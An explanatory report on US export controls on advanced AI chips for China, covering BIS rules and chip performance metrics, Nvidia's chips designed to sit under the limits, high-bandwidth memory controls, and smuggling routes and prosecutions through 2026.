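# US export controls on advanced AI chips for China: the rules, their evasion, their partial reversal and the levies on sales

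## What the chips do and how US law reaches them

Since October 2022 the United States has required a license to export the most powerful chips for training and running artificial intelligence to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. They bind American chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD, as well as foreign factories that make chips with American equipment. Until the spring of 2025 BIS mostly tightened the rules. Since August 2025 it has allowed some sales to China again, at first in return for a share of the revenue. In November 2026 it extended the controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

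The official reason for the controls is military. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) revised the first rules, it wrote that AI models can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wants such models in order to surpass the armed forces of the United States and its allies. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes a further aim of keeping the American lead in chips and AI and slowing the growth of Chinese competitors.

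People who share both aims still disagree about the means. Some want to sell chips to China so that Chinese companies keep depending on American suppliers. Others answer that sales would make up for the shortfall in China's own production. Some critics also think the controls push China to build its own chip industry, though China was already trying to do so. In 2014, eight years before the controls on AI chips, its government set the goal of a world-leading position in every part of the industry by 2030.

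### What an AI chip does

An AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. To process text, a chip turns it into numbers, then multiplies those by the weights and adds up the products, repeating the arithmetic through dozens of layers. The basic step, called a multiply-accumulate, multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. AI chips do huge numbers of these steps at once. The most common type of AI chip is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which was first made to draw video games. Nvidia's data-center GPUs also contain tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers together. The fastest version of the H100, one of the chips that the 2022 rules kept out of China, has 528 tensor cores, according to Nvidia (2022).

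Training finds the weights. The chips run text through the model, compare its prediction of each next word with the word that follows, work out how a small change in each weight would have improved the prediction, and adjust the weights. Developers repeat this over trillions of words, on thousands of chips, for weeks or months. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, does not change the weights. The model produces its answer one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time.

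The American chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), calls semiconductors the "computing, memory, and networking backbone" of AI systems. The corresponding measures of a chip are how fast it calculates, how fast it fetches data from its memory, and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's published figures for the H100 work out to about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, 3.35 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, and 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink, the company's connection between GPUs.

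Memory bandwidth can limit a chip more than processing speed does, as a rough calculation shows. A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in 8 bits (one byte), takes up 70 gigabytes and just fits into the H100's 80. To produce one token, the chip has to read every weight from memory, which takes about 21 milliseconds at full bandwidth. The calculations require two operations per weight, or 140 billion in all, which take about 0.07 milliseconds at peak speed. A chip serving a single user would therefore spend almost all of its time reading memory. Data centers reduce this problem by answering many users at once, so that each reading of the weights serves all of them, but every conversation also adds data that the chip must store and fetch. In training, the chips process large batches of text for each reading of the weights, so calculation speed is usually the main limit.

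That is also why AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor. The H100 has five such stacks.

Links between chips matter because large models do not fit on one chip. Nvidia used a model with 530 billion weights to project the H100's speed at running large models. Even at 8 bits each, those weights alone would need the memory of seven H100s. The chips must constantly pass intermediate results to one another, and in training they must also combine their corrections to the weights after each step. If the links are slow, expensive processors sit idle. On the H100, the standard connection inside a server carries 128 gigabytes per second, and NVLink carries about seven times as much.

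### Who makes them

No single country makes an AI chip from start to finish. Nvidia and AMD design their chips in the United States but own no chip factories. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates the H100 on a process customized for Nvidia. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, supply most of the world's HBM, and the American company Micron is the third-largest supplier.

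The factories depend on a small group of toolmakers. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. Tokyo Electron in Japan and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States make much of the equipment that deposits, etches and inspects the layers of a chip. Chip designers use specialized software, most of it from the American companies Cadence and Synopsys.

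The US government has direct authority over Nvidia and AMD because they are American companies. It has indirect authority over TSMC and the Korean memory makers because their factories use American machines and their customers design chips with American software. Its hold over Dutch and Japanese toolmakers is weaker, so it had to negotiate. According to the Congressional Research Service, it agreed terms with both countries to align their controls on sales to China with its own, although differences remain. The tightest constraint may be on HBM, which BIS restricted from sale to China in December 2024. Some of the experts cited by the Research Service regard HBM as a key chokepoint for China's production of AI chips, including those of Huawei, the telecommunications company that leads the Chinese effort.

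### From statute to license

The United States controls exports under several laws. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021) describes a system that covers weapons, nuclear materials and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. AI chips are dual-use goods and fall under the Export Control Reform Act, which replaced an expired 1979 act and gave the president permanent power to control dual-use exports. President Trump signed it on August 13, 2018, as part of that year's defense authorization act.

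Congress put very little about chips into the statute. It authorized the executive branch to list controlled goods, require licenses for them, and list foreign persons who threaten national security or foreign policy. It also exempted rules made under the statute from the usual duty to publish a proposal and wait for comments, which is why the rules can change so fast. Those of January 2026 and November 2026 both took effect the day they were published.

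BIS uses these powers through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which include the Commerce Control List. Each entry on the list has a code, a technical description, a reason for control and a set of destinations that need a license. The entry for advanced AI chips is 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics, and its official reason for control is "regional stability". BIS also chairs an interagency process with the departments of Defense, State and Energy (Congressional Research Service, 2021).

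A company that wants to sell a batch of H100s must first establish that the chips are subject to the EAR, which is simple for goods in the United States and harder for goods made abroad. It then finds the right entry on the control list and checks whether the destination requires a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule of November 2026, dropped an unenforced worldwide license requirement. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), licenses are now required for countries in three groups and for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception in those five for American companies. The most important group here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China and, with it, Hong Kong. The rules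 name Macau separately.

Whether a sale needs a license depends on the buyer as well as the destination. If the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, the seller needs a license wherever the chips are going. This applies to a Chinese company's data center in Germany as well as one in Shanghai. The requirement dates from November 2023. After doubts arose about it, BIS issued guidance on May 31, 2026, confirming that it was still in force, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Some uses, such as work on certain supercomputers, separately require a license.

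BIS also keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign companies, institutes and individuals to which exports need a license, often including goods that could otherwise go to China freely. Huawei has been on it since 2019. The list's weakness is that it covers only the parties it names. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of Honor, a business that Huawei sold to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. Huawei reportedly moved research teams and chip-design capabilities to Honor, which BIS did not list and which went back to licensing foreign technology. In September 2025 BIS published a rule to extend the controls to affiliates of listed companies. It suspended the rule that November for a year, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027.

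### What happens to an application

How restrictive a license requirement is depends on the policy officials use to review applications. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its merits. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also adopted a presumption of approval for many sales outside the embargoed countries. The review policy also affects whether companies apply. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of certain chips to China, including the Nvidia H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, and the agency expected that change alone to bring about 100 more applications a year.

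The regulations distinguish three kinds of movement. An export leaves the United States for another country. A reexport goes from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country, as when a data center in Malaysia sells its servers to another company there. The license requirement can apply to any of them, so a chip can remain controlled long after its first sale. But the review policy may differ. Case-by-case review of the H200, for example, applies only to exports from the United States. Applications to ship identical chips to China from anywhere else still face a presumption of denial, so chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan must first travel to the United States, where an independent laboratory has to test samples from each batch.

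### How the rules cover a chip made in Taiwan

An H100 can go from TSMC's factory to an assembler in Asia and on to a customer without entering the United States. The US has jurisdiction over it under the foreign direct product rule, which applies the EAR to some foreign-made goods because of the technology used to make them. The rule has several versions for different goods and buyers. In 2020 BIS used one to stop foreign factories that relied on American technology from making chips for Huawei.

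The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets out the version of the rule for AI chips, which has a test for the product and a test for the destination. A chip passes the product test if it falls under 3A090 or one of a few related entries and also meets one of two conditions. Either the chip is the direct product of specified technology or software subject to US rules, or it was made in a plant that is itself, or has any "major component" that is, the direct product of specified American technology or software.

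The rule is broad because it defines a major component as any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. A machine built in another country with the specified American technology also counts, and a single essential machine is enough to meet the test. A modern factory probably could not make an H100 without meeting it.

The destination test originally applied only to certain groups of countries and to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS made it worldwide in January 2025, and Morrison Foerster note that the rule of November 2026 kept it that way. The Taiwanese H100 is therefore subject to the EAR wherever it goes. Whether a particular sale needs a license still depends on the entry, destination, buyer and use, so a sale from Taiwan to Shanghai needs one but a sale to Japan may not.

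These controls depend on the factory knowing what it is making and for whom, but a customer may be a front for someone else or may understate what the finished chip can do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-center chip. They can rebut the presumption with a specification from a designer that the bureau has approved or authorized, or, under certain conditions, by showing that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion). The November 2026 rule narrowed these options for designers without approval, depending on where they or their parent companies are based.

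### Measuring a chip

To decide which chips fall under 3A090, BIS needed a measure that works for products of different makes. The main one is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulates per second. The formula doubles it because manufacturers count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The calculation therefore amounts to multiplying the datasheet's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits. Bit length is included because chips process lower-precision numbers faster, and without it a manufacturer's 8-bit figure would look twice as good as the 16-bit figure for the same hardware. If a chip handles several formats, the highest result counts, and if it has several processing units, their results are added together.

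BIS counts a chip's operations per second without sparsity, a technique that doubles the rate by skipping some of the multiplications when enough of the weights are zero. Nvidia's datasheet lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, so the rate BIS counts is half that.

| Number format | Published peak (trillions per second) | Without sparsity | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
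| 8-bit | 3,958 | 1,979 | 15,832 |
| 16-bit | 1,979 | 989.5 | 15,832 |
| 64-bit (tensor cores) | 67 | 67 | 4,288 |

The H100's TPP is therefore about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 at which 3A090 covers a data-center chip of any size.

A limit on TPP alone would invite buyers to order a larger number of small chips, each just under the line, and connect them. Hence the other measure:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

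The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable area covers logic dies made with non-planar transistors, which rise from the surface of the silicon; the memory stacks do not count. The H100's applicable area is 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4. Nvidia sells the chip with 132 of its 144 main processing blocks in use, and the idle blocks still count toward the area. Switching off more of them would lower both TPP and performance density without changing the silicon.

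Neither formula includes memory bandwidth or the speed of links. BIS controls HBM in a separate paragraph of 3A090, but that paragraph applies only to memory sold by itself, not to memory already packaged with a processor. The policy for reviewing sales to China has included a limit on total memory bandwidth alongside TPP only since January 2026. Before that, a designer could get under the limits by reducing processing speed while keeping the memory fast. This greatly reduced a chip's performance in training models, but reduced it much less in running them. Nvidia's H20, a version of the H100 modified for the Chinese market, was such a chip, with fewer cores but high-bandwidth memory.

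## The first rules and the chips designed to fit beneath them, 2022 to 2024

Before 2022 the United States restricted chip sales to China mainly by listing individual companies. The main one was Huawei, which the first Trump administration listed in 2019 and cut off from TSMC in 2020. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says Huawei bought several years' supply of critical American chips before the 2020 restrictions. BIS still reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, between November 2020 and April 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service. Chinese companies that were not on the list could generally still buy Nvidia's best AI chips.

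In late August 2022 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed licenses to sell China the A100, its main AI chip at the time, and the H100, the A100's successor. AMD received a similar letter about its MI250. The export regulations let BIS tell a company that certain sales need a license without first publishing a rule. Such letters take effect quickly, but they bind only the companies that receive them, so a rival with a comparable chip could have kept selling it to China.

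Three weeks later President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, explained the thinking in a speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He said that the United States had previously used a "sliding scale" and tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but that for technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Under the old approach the government could raise its limit whenever a new generation appeared, but seeking the largest possible lead gave it reason to leave the limit where it was.

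Sullivan also pointed to Russia, where he said export restrictions had forced the army to use chips from dishwashers in its equipment. He concluded that, besides preventing transfers, controls could harm an adversary and, over time, weaken its forces.

### The rule of October 7, 2022

The new policy became law in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The law firm Covington's summary, *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), called it "a sweeping change" and traced it to Sullivan's speech. The rule created entry 3A090 for advanced chips and entry 4A090 for computers that contain them. It set a presumption of denial for nearly all sales of either to China. BIS expected about 1,600 more license applications a year.

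In its first version, 3A090 covered a chip only if the chip passed both of these marks:

- a score of 4,800 or more for operations per second (in trillions) multiplied by bit length, the measure that BIS later defined more precisely and renamed TPP;
- a total transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second or more over the chip's connections to other chips, not counting memory.

The A100 was just over the threshold. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, and its NVLink connection alone carries 600 gigabytes per second. The H100 was far over the threshold, with a score of 15,832 and an NVLink connection that carries 900 gigabytes per second.

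BIS included link speed because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. According to *Where the Chips Fall*, a CSIS history of the controls, officials assumed that AI capability came from raw processing power and the ability to connect many processors. A chip that calculated quickly but exchanged data slowly with other chips seemed poorly suited to building a supercomputer. Leaving such chips unrestricted also let American companies keep part of their Chinese business, in line with the administration's slogan of a "small yard" with a "high fence".

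The rule also restricted chipmaking, since a ban on buying chips would achieve little if China could make its own. BIS added advanced chipmaking equipment to its list of controlled items. It also required a license for any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the seller knew that a Chinese factory would use it to develop or produce advanced chips. For logic chips, "advanced" meant the 14- or 16-nanometer generation or newer. BIS reviewed license applications case by case for factories in China owned by companies from the US or allied countries.

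The restrictions on people were more unusual. American citizens, residents and companies now needed a license to ship or service equipment for advanced chip production in China, even if the equipment was foreign and outside US export rules. An American engineer could no longer maintain a European machine in such a factory without permission. Earlier restrictions on people generally applied only when Americans knew their work would support a weapons program. BIS argued that China deliberately blurs the line between civilian and military industry, so Americans often cannot know. Some companies objected that employers would stop hiring Americans, and one commenter predicted that engineers would give up their citizenship. BIS kept the restriction, but in 2023 it exempted clerical work and carrying out decisions made by others.

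BIS also began requiring licenses to supply many foreign-made goods produced with American technology to 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, including seven national supercomputing centers and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. The most concrete evidence of military use involved another of the 28, the National University of Defense Technology, which had used American processors in two supercomputers, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2. US officials believed both were being used in work on nuclear explosives.

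The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in general terms that China was using advanced computing for military planning and logistics, electronic warfare, radar and jamming, and the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons. It also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens. One commenter answered that most Chinese weapons run on older chips made in China, which the controls would hardly affect. BIS partly agreed in 2023, but replied that the most advanced weapons, and the supercomputers that help to design them, do need advanced chips. The argument for the controls therefore rests more on the computers used to design weapons than on the chips inside them.

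### The A800 and the H800

Nvidia soon had replacements. The A800 was an A100 with its NVLink speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was an H100 with its link speed also cut, to 400 gigabytes per second according to the Congressional Research Service or 300 according to CSIS. Even with the higher figure, adding 128 for the standard server connection brought the H800's total to 528, below the limit of 600. Both chips kept the processing power that put the originals over the 4,800 limit, but they were legal because a chip needed a license only if it exceeded both limits.

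How much performance a buyer lost depended on how long the chips spent waiting for one another. If an H100 spends 90 percent of its training time calculating and 10 percent exchanging data over NVLink, the same training takes about 12 percent longer on an H800. The H800 calculates just as fast, but its 400-gigabyte-per-second link makes the exchanges take 2.25 times as long. The real share of time spent on exchanges varies with the model, and engineers can reduce it by dividing the work so that chips communicate less or by calculating while data is in transit.

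That was a modest penalty for a control meant to keep the US lead as large as possible. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s for the language model that made it famous. CSIS concludes that BIS put too much weight on link speed and did not foresee how easily manufacturers could get around a limit on it, for example by understating the speed or selling chips with a setting customers could change later.

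### Density in place of links

BIS came to much the same view, writing in its October 2023 rule that chips outside the original limits could give "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. The rule, in force from November 17, removed the link-speed test from 3A090. Reaching the 4,800 threshold was now enough to require a license, so the A800 and H800 both needed one.

BIS added performance density so that buyers could not get around the TPP limit with many small chips. Four equal pieces of an H100, for example, would each have a TPP of about 3,960, under the limit, but would keep the H100's density of about 19.4. The new entry covered data-center chips that met any one of four descriptions:

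| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4,800 or more | any |
| a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The rule did not cover small chips with a TPP below 1,600, whatever their density. But matching one H100 would take ten of them, each with its own package and connections. The rule also exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 that were neither designed nor marketed for data centers, which excluded most gaming hardware.

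License applications to export data-center chips under paragraph a to China faced a presumption of denial. Paragraph b covered chips between these and the unrestricted ones. For this middle band, BIS created an exception called Notified Advanced Computing, which let the government judge each product individually. A seller could notify BIS of a planned shipment, and officials from several agencies then had 25 days to decide whether to object.

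BIS also extended the license requirement to dozens of countries through which chips might reach China, mostly with a presumption of approval.

### The H20

In November 2023, the month the rule took effect, Nvidia announced three more chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2. The most important, the H20, used the H100's silicon with fewer working cores, which reduced its TPP to about 2,368, or 15 percent of the H100's. Its die area was the same 814 square millimeters, so its performance density was about 2.9.

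Those two numbers keep the chip outside all four descriptions. Its TPP is less than half of 4,800, and its density is well below 5.92. It is dense enough for the first description in paragraph b, but its TPP is 32 points too low. Its TPP is high enough for the second, but its density is about 9 percent below the required 3.2. The TPP threshold of 2,400 was therefore the limit that constrained the design, and Nvidia stayed just over 1 percent below it. Because the chip also stayed out of the middle band, Nvidia did not have to notify BIS.

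The rule did not require Nvidia to reduce memory bandwidth. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of HBM running at about 4 terabytes per second, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100. Because BIS had dropped its test of link speed between chips, Nvidia could also restore NVLink to the full 900 gigabytes per second.

In the earlier example of a model with 70 billion one-byte weights, the H100 takes about 21 milliseconds to read the weights for each token, and the H20 takes about 17.5. The H20 takes nearly seven times as long as the H100 to do the arithmetic, but this is still only half a millisecond. So for a single user, the weakened H20 is about a fifth faster than the H100, which the United States had banned.

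The H20's advantage shrinks as a data center serves more people at once, because each user adds another half millisecond of arithmetic. On these idealized figures, the H20's processors become the bottleneck at around 37 simultaneous users, and the H100's at nearly 300. In practice the H100 might run out of memory first, because loading the weights leaves it 10 gigabytes for data from users' conversations, compared with 26 on the H20.

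In training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit, a developer would need almost seven H20s to match one H100. According to CSIS, Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI found that the H20 offered much worse value than Nvidia's H200 for training the most advanced models, but not for running them. He recommended that the government ban the H20. Nvidia at one point told investors to expect sales of more than a million H20s in China in 2024, worth $12 billion.

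### Memory, tools and 140 more names

BIS's next large revision, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), issued on December 2, added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to 3A090. The test is again based on density, and a stack needs a license if its bandwidth is more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. BIS chose density over total bandwidth so that buyers could not get around the limit by using more, smaller stacks. Every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit. BIS made an exception for stacks below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, mainly so that American and allied companies could keep sending memory to their own packaging plants in China and getting it back inside finished chips.

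The target was China's own AI chips, which BIS said depended on imported HBM. Huawei bought most of its HBM from Samsung, according to the think tank CSIS. CSIS also cites an estimate by Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis that HBM makes up about half the cost of manufacturing an Nvidia AI chip.

The H20 stayed legal because the new control did not cover memory packaged with a processor. BIS reasoned that the limits on TPP and performance density, unchanged since 2023, were enough for such products, and the H20 was still beneath them. A Chinese company could no longer buy advanced HBM to put in its own chips, but it could buy the same kind of memory inside an Nvidia chip. CSIS expected this to give Nvidia a considerable advantage over its Chinese competitors.

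Reuters reported in late July 2024 that controls on HBM were likely, and by early August, four months before the rule came out, Chinese companies were already stockpiling. BIS had earlier defended the sudden start of the 2022 rule by arguing that a six-month delay would let Chinese companies stock up. CSIS regards the slow pace of updates as one of the policy's greatest weaknesses, because the United States and its allies had managed about one a year and China responded much faster.

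The rest of the package dealt with chip factories. BIS had found that Chinese chipmakers were buying foreign-made tools that relied on American technology, so it extended its jurisdiction to certain tools if they contain a chip made with American equipment. It presumes that every chip was. BIS exempted 33 countries from much of this, including Japan and most of the European Union, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia or Singapore.

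On the same day BIS added 140 organizations to the Entity List. Most were Chinese toolmakers and their subsidiaries, but the list also included chip factories, investment firms, and companies in Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The restrictions on advanced factories in principle already covered much of what these organizations were doing, but a supplier could accept a customer's word that a machine was for older chips. SMIC had even linked an advanced factory to an older one with a bridge that carried wafers between them on an automated track, so a tool sold to the older factory could serve both. BIS now told suppliers to treat such a connection as a warning sign. Naming an organization leaves less room for error, and CSIS adds that it helps the Dutch and Japanese governments, which have fewer officials to investigate buyers.

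The most conspicuous omission was CXMT, China's leading maker of ordinary computer memory and one of only two Chinese companies that CSIS thought had a credible path to advanced HBM. CSIS attributes the omission to the toolmakers, which were receiving very large orders from CXMT as it expanded rapidly. According to an unconfirmed report in the trade press, the Japanese government argued strongly against listing CXMT.

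### The trouble with published limits

Critics of this approach say that companies can use every limit as a specification for new designs. Nvidia adapted its chips to two sets of limits in just over a year, and the Congressional Research Service says AMD did something similar. The 2022 rule counted memory chips as advanced if a certain dimension of their circuits was 18 nanometers or less, and the Chinese company CXMT reportedly recalculated its own figures to come out above that threshold. In December 2024 BIS replaced that test with limits on memory cell size and storage density, because factories had been able to pack in more memory without reducing the dimension used in the 2022 rule.

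In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular "cut line" in a way that enabled China to do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." But BIS had taken about a year to restrict the A800 after it went on sale, and the government did not require a license for the H20 until April 2025, seventeen months after Nvidia announced it.

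Defenders of the controls can answer that sales of chips below the performance limits were intended. CSIS lists among the aims of the controls allowing American companies to keep some Chinese revenue by selling products that seemed less dangerous. Nvidia has wanted more access to the Chinese market than that. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, argued that restrictions risk spurring the growth of an industry led by its competitors. Sales of weaker chips at least reduce that risk, since a customer who can buy an H20 has less reason to switch to Huawei.

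Defenders can also argue that a weaker chip still raises the buyer's costs. Nvidia's sales forecast implies a price of roughly $12,000 for an H20. At that price, matching the arithmetic performance of one H100 would take about $80,000 worth of H20s, plus the cost of additional servers, electricity and networking. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that his company had never lacked money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The buyer's extra costs should also grow if the limit stays at 2,400 while Nvidia's unrestricted chips improve, because the gap would widen with every generation, as Sullivan's policy called for.

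The reply hardly works for the H800, whose buyers lost little, as BIS itself came to accept. It works well for the H20 in training, but mostly fails for the H20 in running models for users, because BIS had limited processing power and the constraint was often memory. So a published limit can put buyers at a real disadvantage if it measures whatever constrains the use that the government cares about. Each time, BIS chose a measure that fit its view of AI when it wrote the rule. In 2022 and 2023 it was thinking mainly of training, and running models has since become a large part of the demand for chips.

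Without published limits, officials could judge every chip individually, as they did in the letters of August 2022 and in the middle band of the 2023 rule. Engineers would then have no threshold to design beneath, but companies would have to develop products without knowing whether they could sell them. Many companies that commented on the 2022 rule wanted more precision and complained that they could not tell how to count an "operation". BIS gave them an exact formula, which also made it easier to calculate how much performance a chip could keep while staying under the limit.

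By the summer of 2024 some Chinese customers seemed to be losing interest in the H20. Nvidia reportedly stopped taking new orders in August. Huawei's chips were improving, and the Chinese government had reportedly told companies to buy less from Nvidia. CSIS suggests that demand may also have fallen because smuggling had grown so much that buyers could get the banned chips instead.

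## Smuggling: how banned chips reach China and how many do

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, judged in late 2023 that smugglers were moving fairly few banned chips to China but expected the number to grow, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). By summer 2024, the Wall Street Journal had reported more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces, and the New York Times had found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. One vendor told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. China does not ban the sale of these chips, so the trade there is fairly open.

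CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) attributes demand for banned chips to their better performance, larger supply and more mature software compared with what Chinese AI companies could buy legally. Of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 whose training hardware was public, only two were trained on Chinese chips. Epoch AI estimates that buyers pay resellers roughly one and a half to two times the server manufacturer's price.

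The customers include businesses and universities. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 H100s for a maker of electrical appliances. The nonprofit C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit networks, found Chinese universities among the buyers, including one that supplies a ship-design institute owned by a state defense manufacturer.

### The routes

Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that will use them. Others go through server builders such as Super Micro and Dell, or through a few large distributors and many small resellers around the world (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). The more companies a server passes through, the less its manufacturer knows about who has it.

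In the usual scheme, an intermediary company orders servers and supplies false papers naming an acceptable user in an acceptable country. The servers travel to Malaysia, Singapore or another transit point, where smugglers relabel or repackage them and send them on to China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes much the same pattern in five American prosecutions. Malaysia and Singapore suited smugglers because shipments there could look lawful. Until November 2026, a company in either country could in practice buy the chips without a license unless its headquarters or parent company was in China or another restricted country.

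CNAS considers two smuggling schemes most likely to move large volumes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers and reexport them. In the other, a real cloud company acts as the front, buying large quantities directly from server builders or chip designers and passing on only some of them. A cloud company is harder to catch because it has a data center to show visitors and an obvious reason to order thousands of chips. It can also resell servers months after delivery, long after the exporter's checks have ended. Epoch AI's list of suspected cases includes Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to Bloomberg, Megaspeed's data centers held about 50,000 fewer Nvidia chips than it had imported. A Chinese executive allegedly diverted servers on the company's behalf, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

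### The prosecutions

Most of the public detail comes from American indictments, which are accusations. Two of the cases below have produced guilty pleas.

In August 2025, federal prosecutors in Los Angeles accused two Chinese citizens living in the area of sending Nvidia GPUs to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. The alleged exports began in October 2022, the month of the first controls, and lasted until July 2025, according to *5G CATS*, a paper on tracking chips (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026). Epoch AI attributes about 1,600 H100s to the company in the case, ALX Solutions.

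An indictment that November accused two Americans and two Chinese nationals of using a company called Janford Realtor, which had never sold any real estate, to ship chips through Malaysia and Thailand. According to Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs*, the first two of four alleged exports contained about 400 A100s. Prosecutors wrote that China's military sought such chips to design and test weapons, including weapons of mass destruction (Fortune, 2025). That claim describes military demand in general and does not establish that these 400 chips went to a weapons laboratory.

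The evidence is firmer for a company called Hao Global. Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s in that case and, citing a plea deal, believes they reached China.

The largest case became public in March 2026, when prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, along with Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and a contractor, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. They allege that the men arranged the purchase of $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 through a company in Southeast Asia that was buying for customers in China. Engadget's *Three people have been charged with illegally exporting NVIDIA GPUs to China* reports allegations that a logistics company repackaged the servers in Taiwan and that dummy servers were kept ready for Super Micro's own compliance inspectors. The chips included H200s and B200s. The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the generation after the H100 and H200. Prosecutors did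 not charge Super Micro itself.

The $2.5 billion is the value of everything sold to the intermediary. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of servers in China, from shipments in April and May 2025. Prosecutors allege that the intermediary sent on most of the rest, relying partly on the argument that it had nowhere to put so many machines.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate the export controls. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), and his trial has reportedly moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang was a fugitive when the Justice Department announced the charges. Sun's plea settles his own guilt and makes it much harder to dispute that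 a scheme existed, but the case against Liaw still has to go before a jury.

In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors also charged nine people with illegally exporting AI servers to mainland China. One worked for Nvidia and two for Super Micro, according to the Associated Press's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026).

On October 1, 2026, federal authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a server business near Los Angeles. *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) announced charges of conspiracy and smuggling, and *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reported a further charge of conspiracy to launder money. Prosecutors allege that Lui and others bought restricted servers in 2023 and 2024 and moved them through Malaysia and Singapore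 with false documents about the end users. The servers allegedly contained Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips and its RTX 4090 and 5090 gaming cards. Two shipping companies in Malaysia paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024, according to the indictment. In one alleged deal, Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million. At that price, $300 million would buy a little over 1,000 servers.

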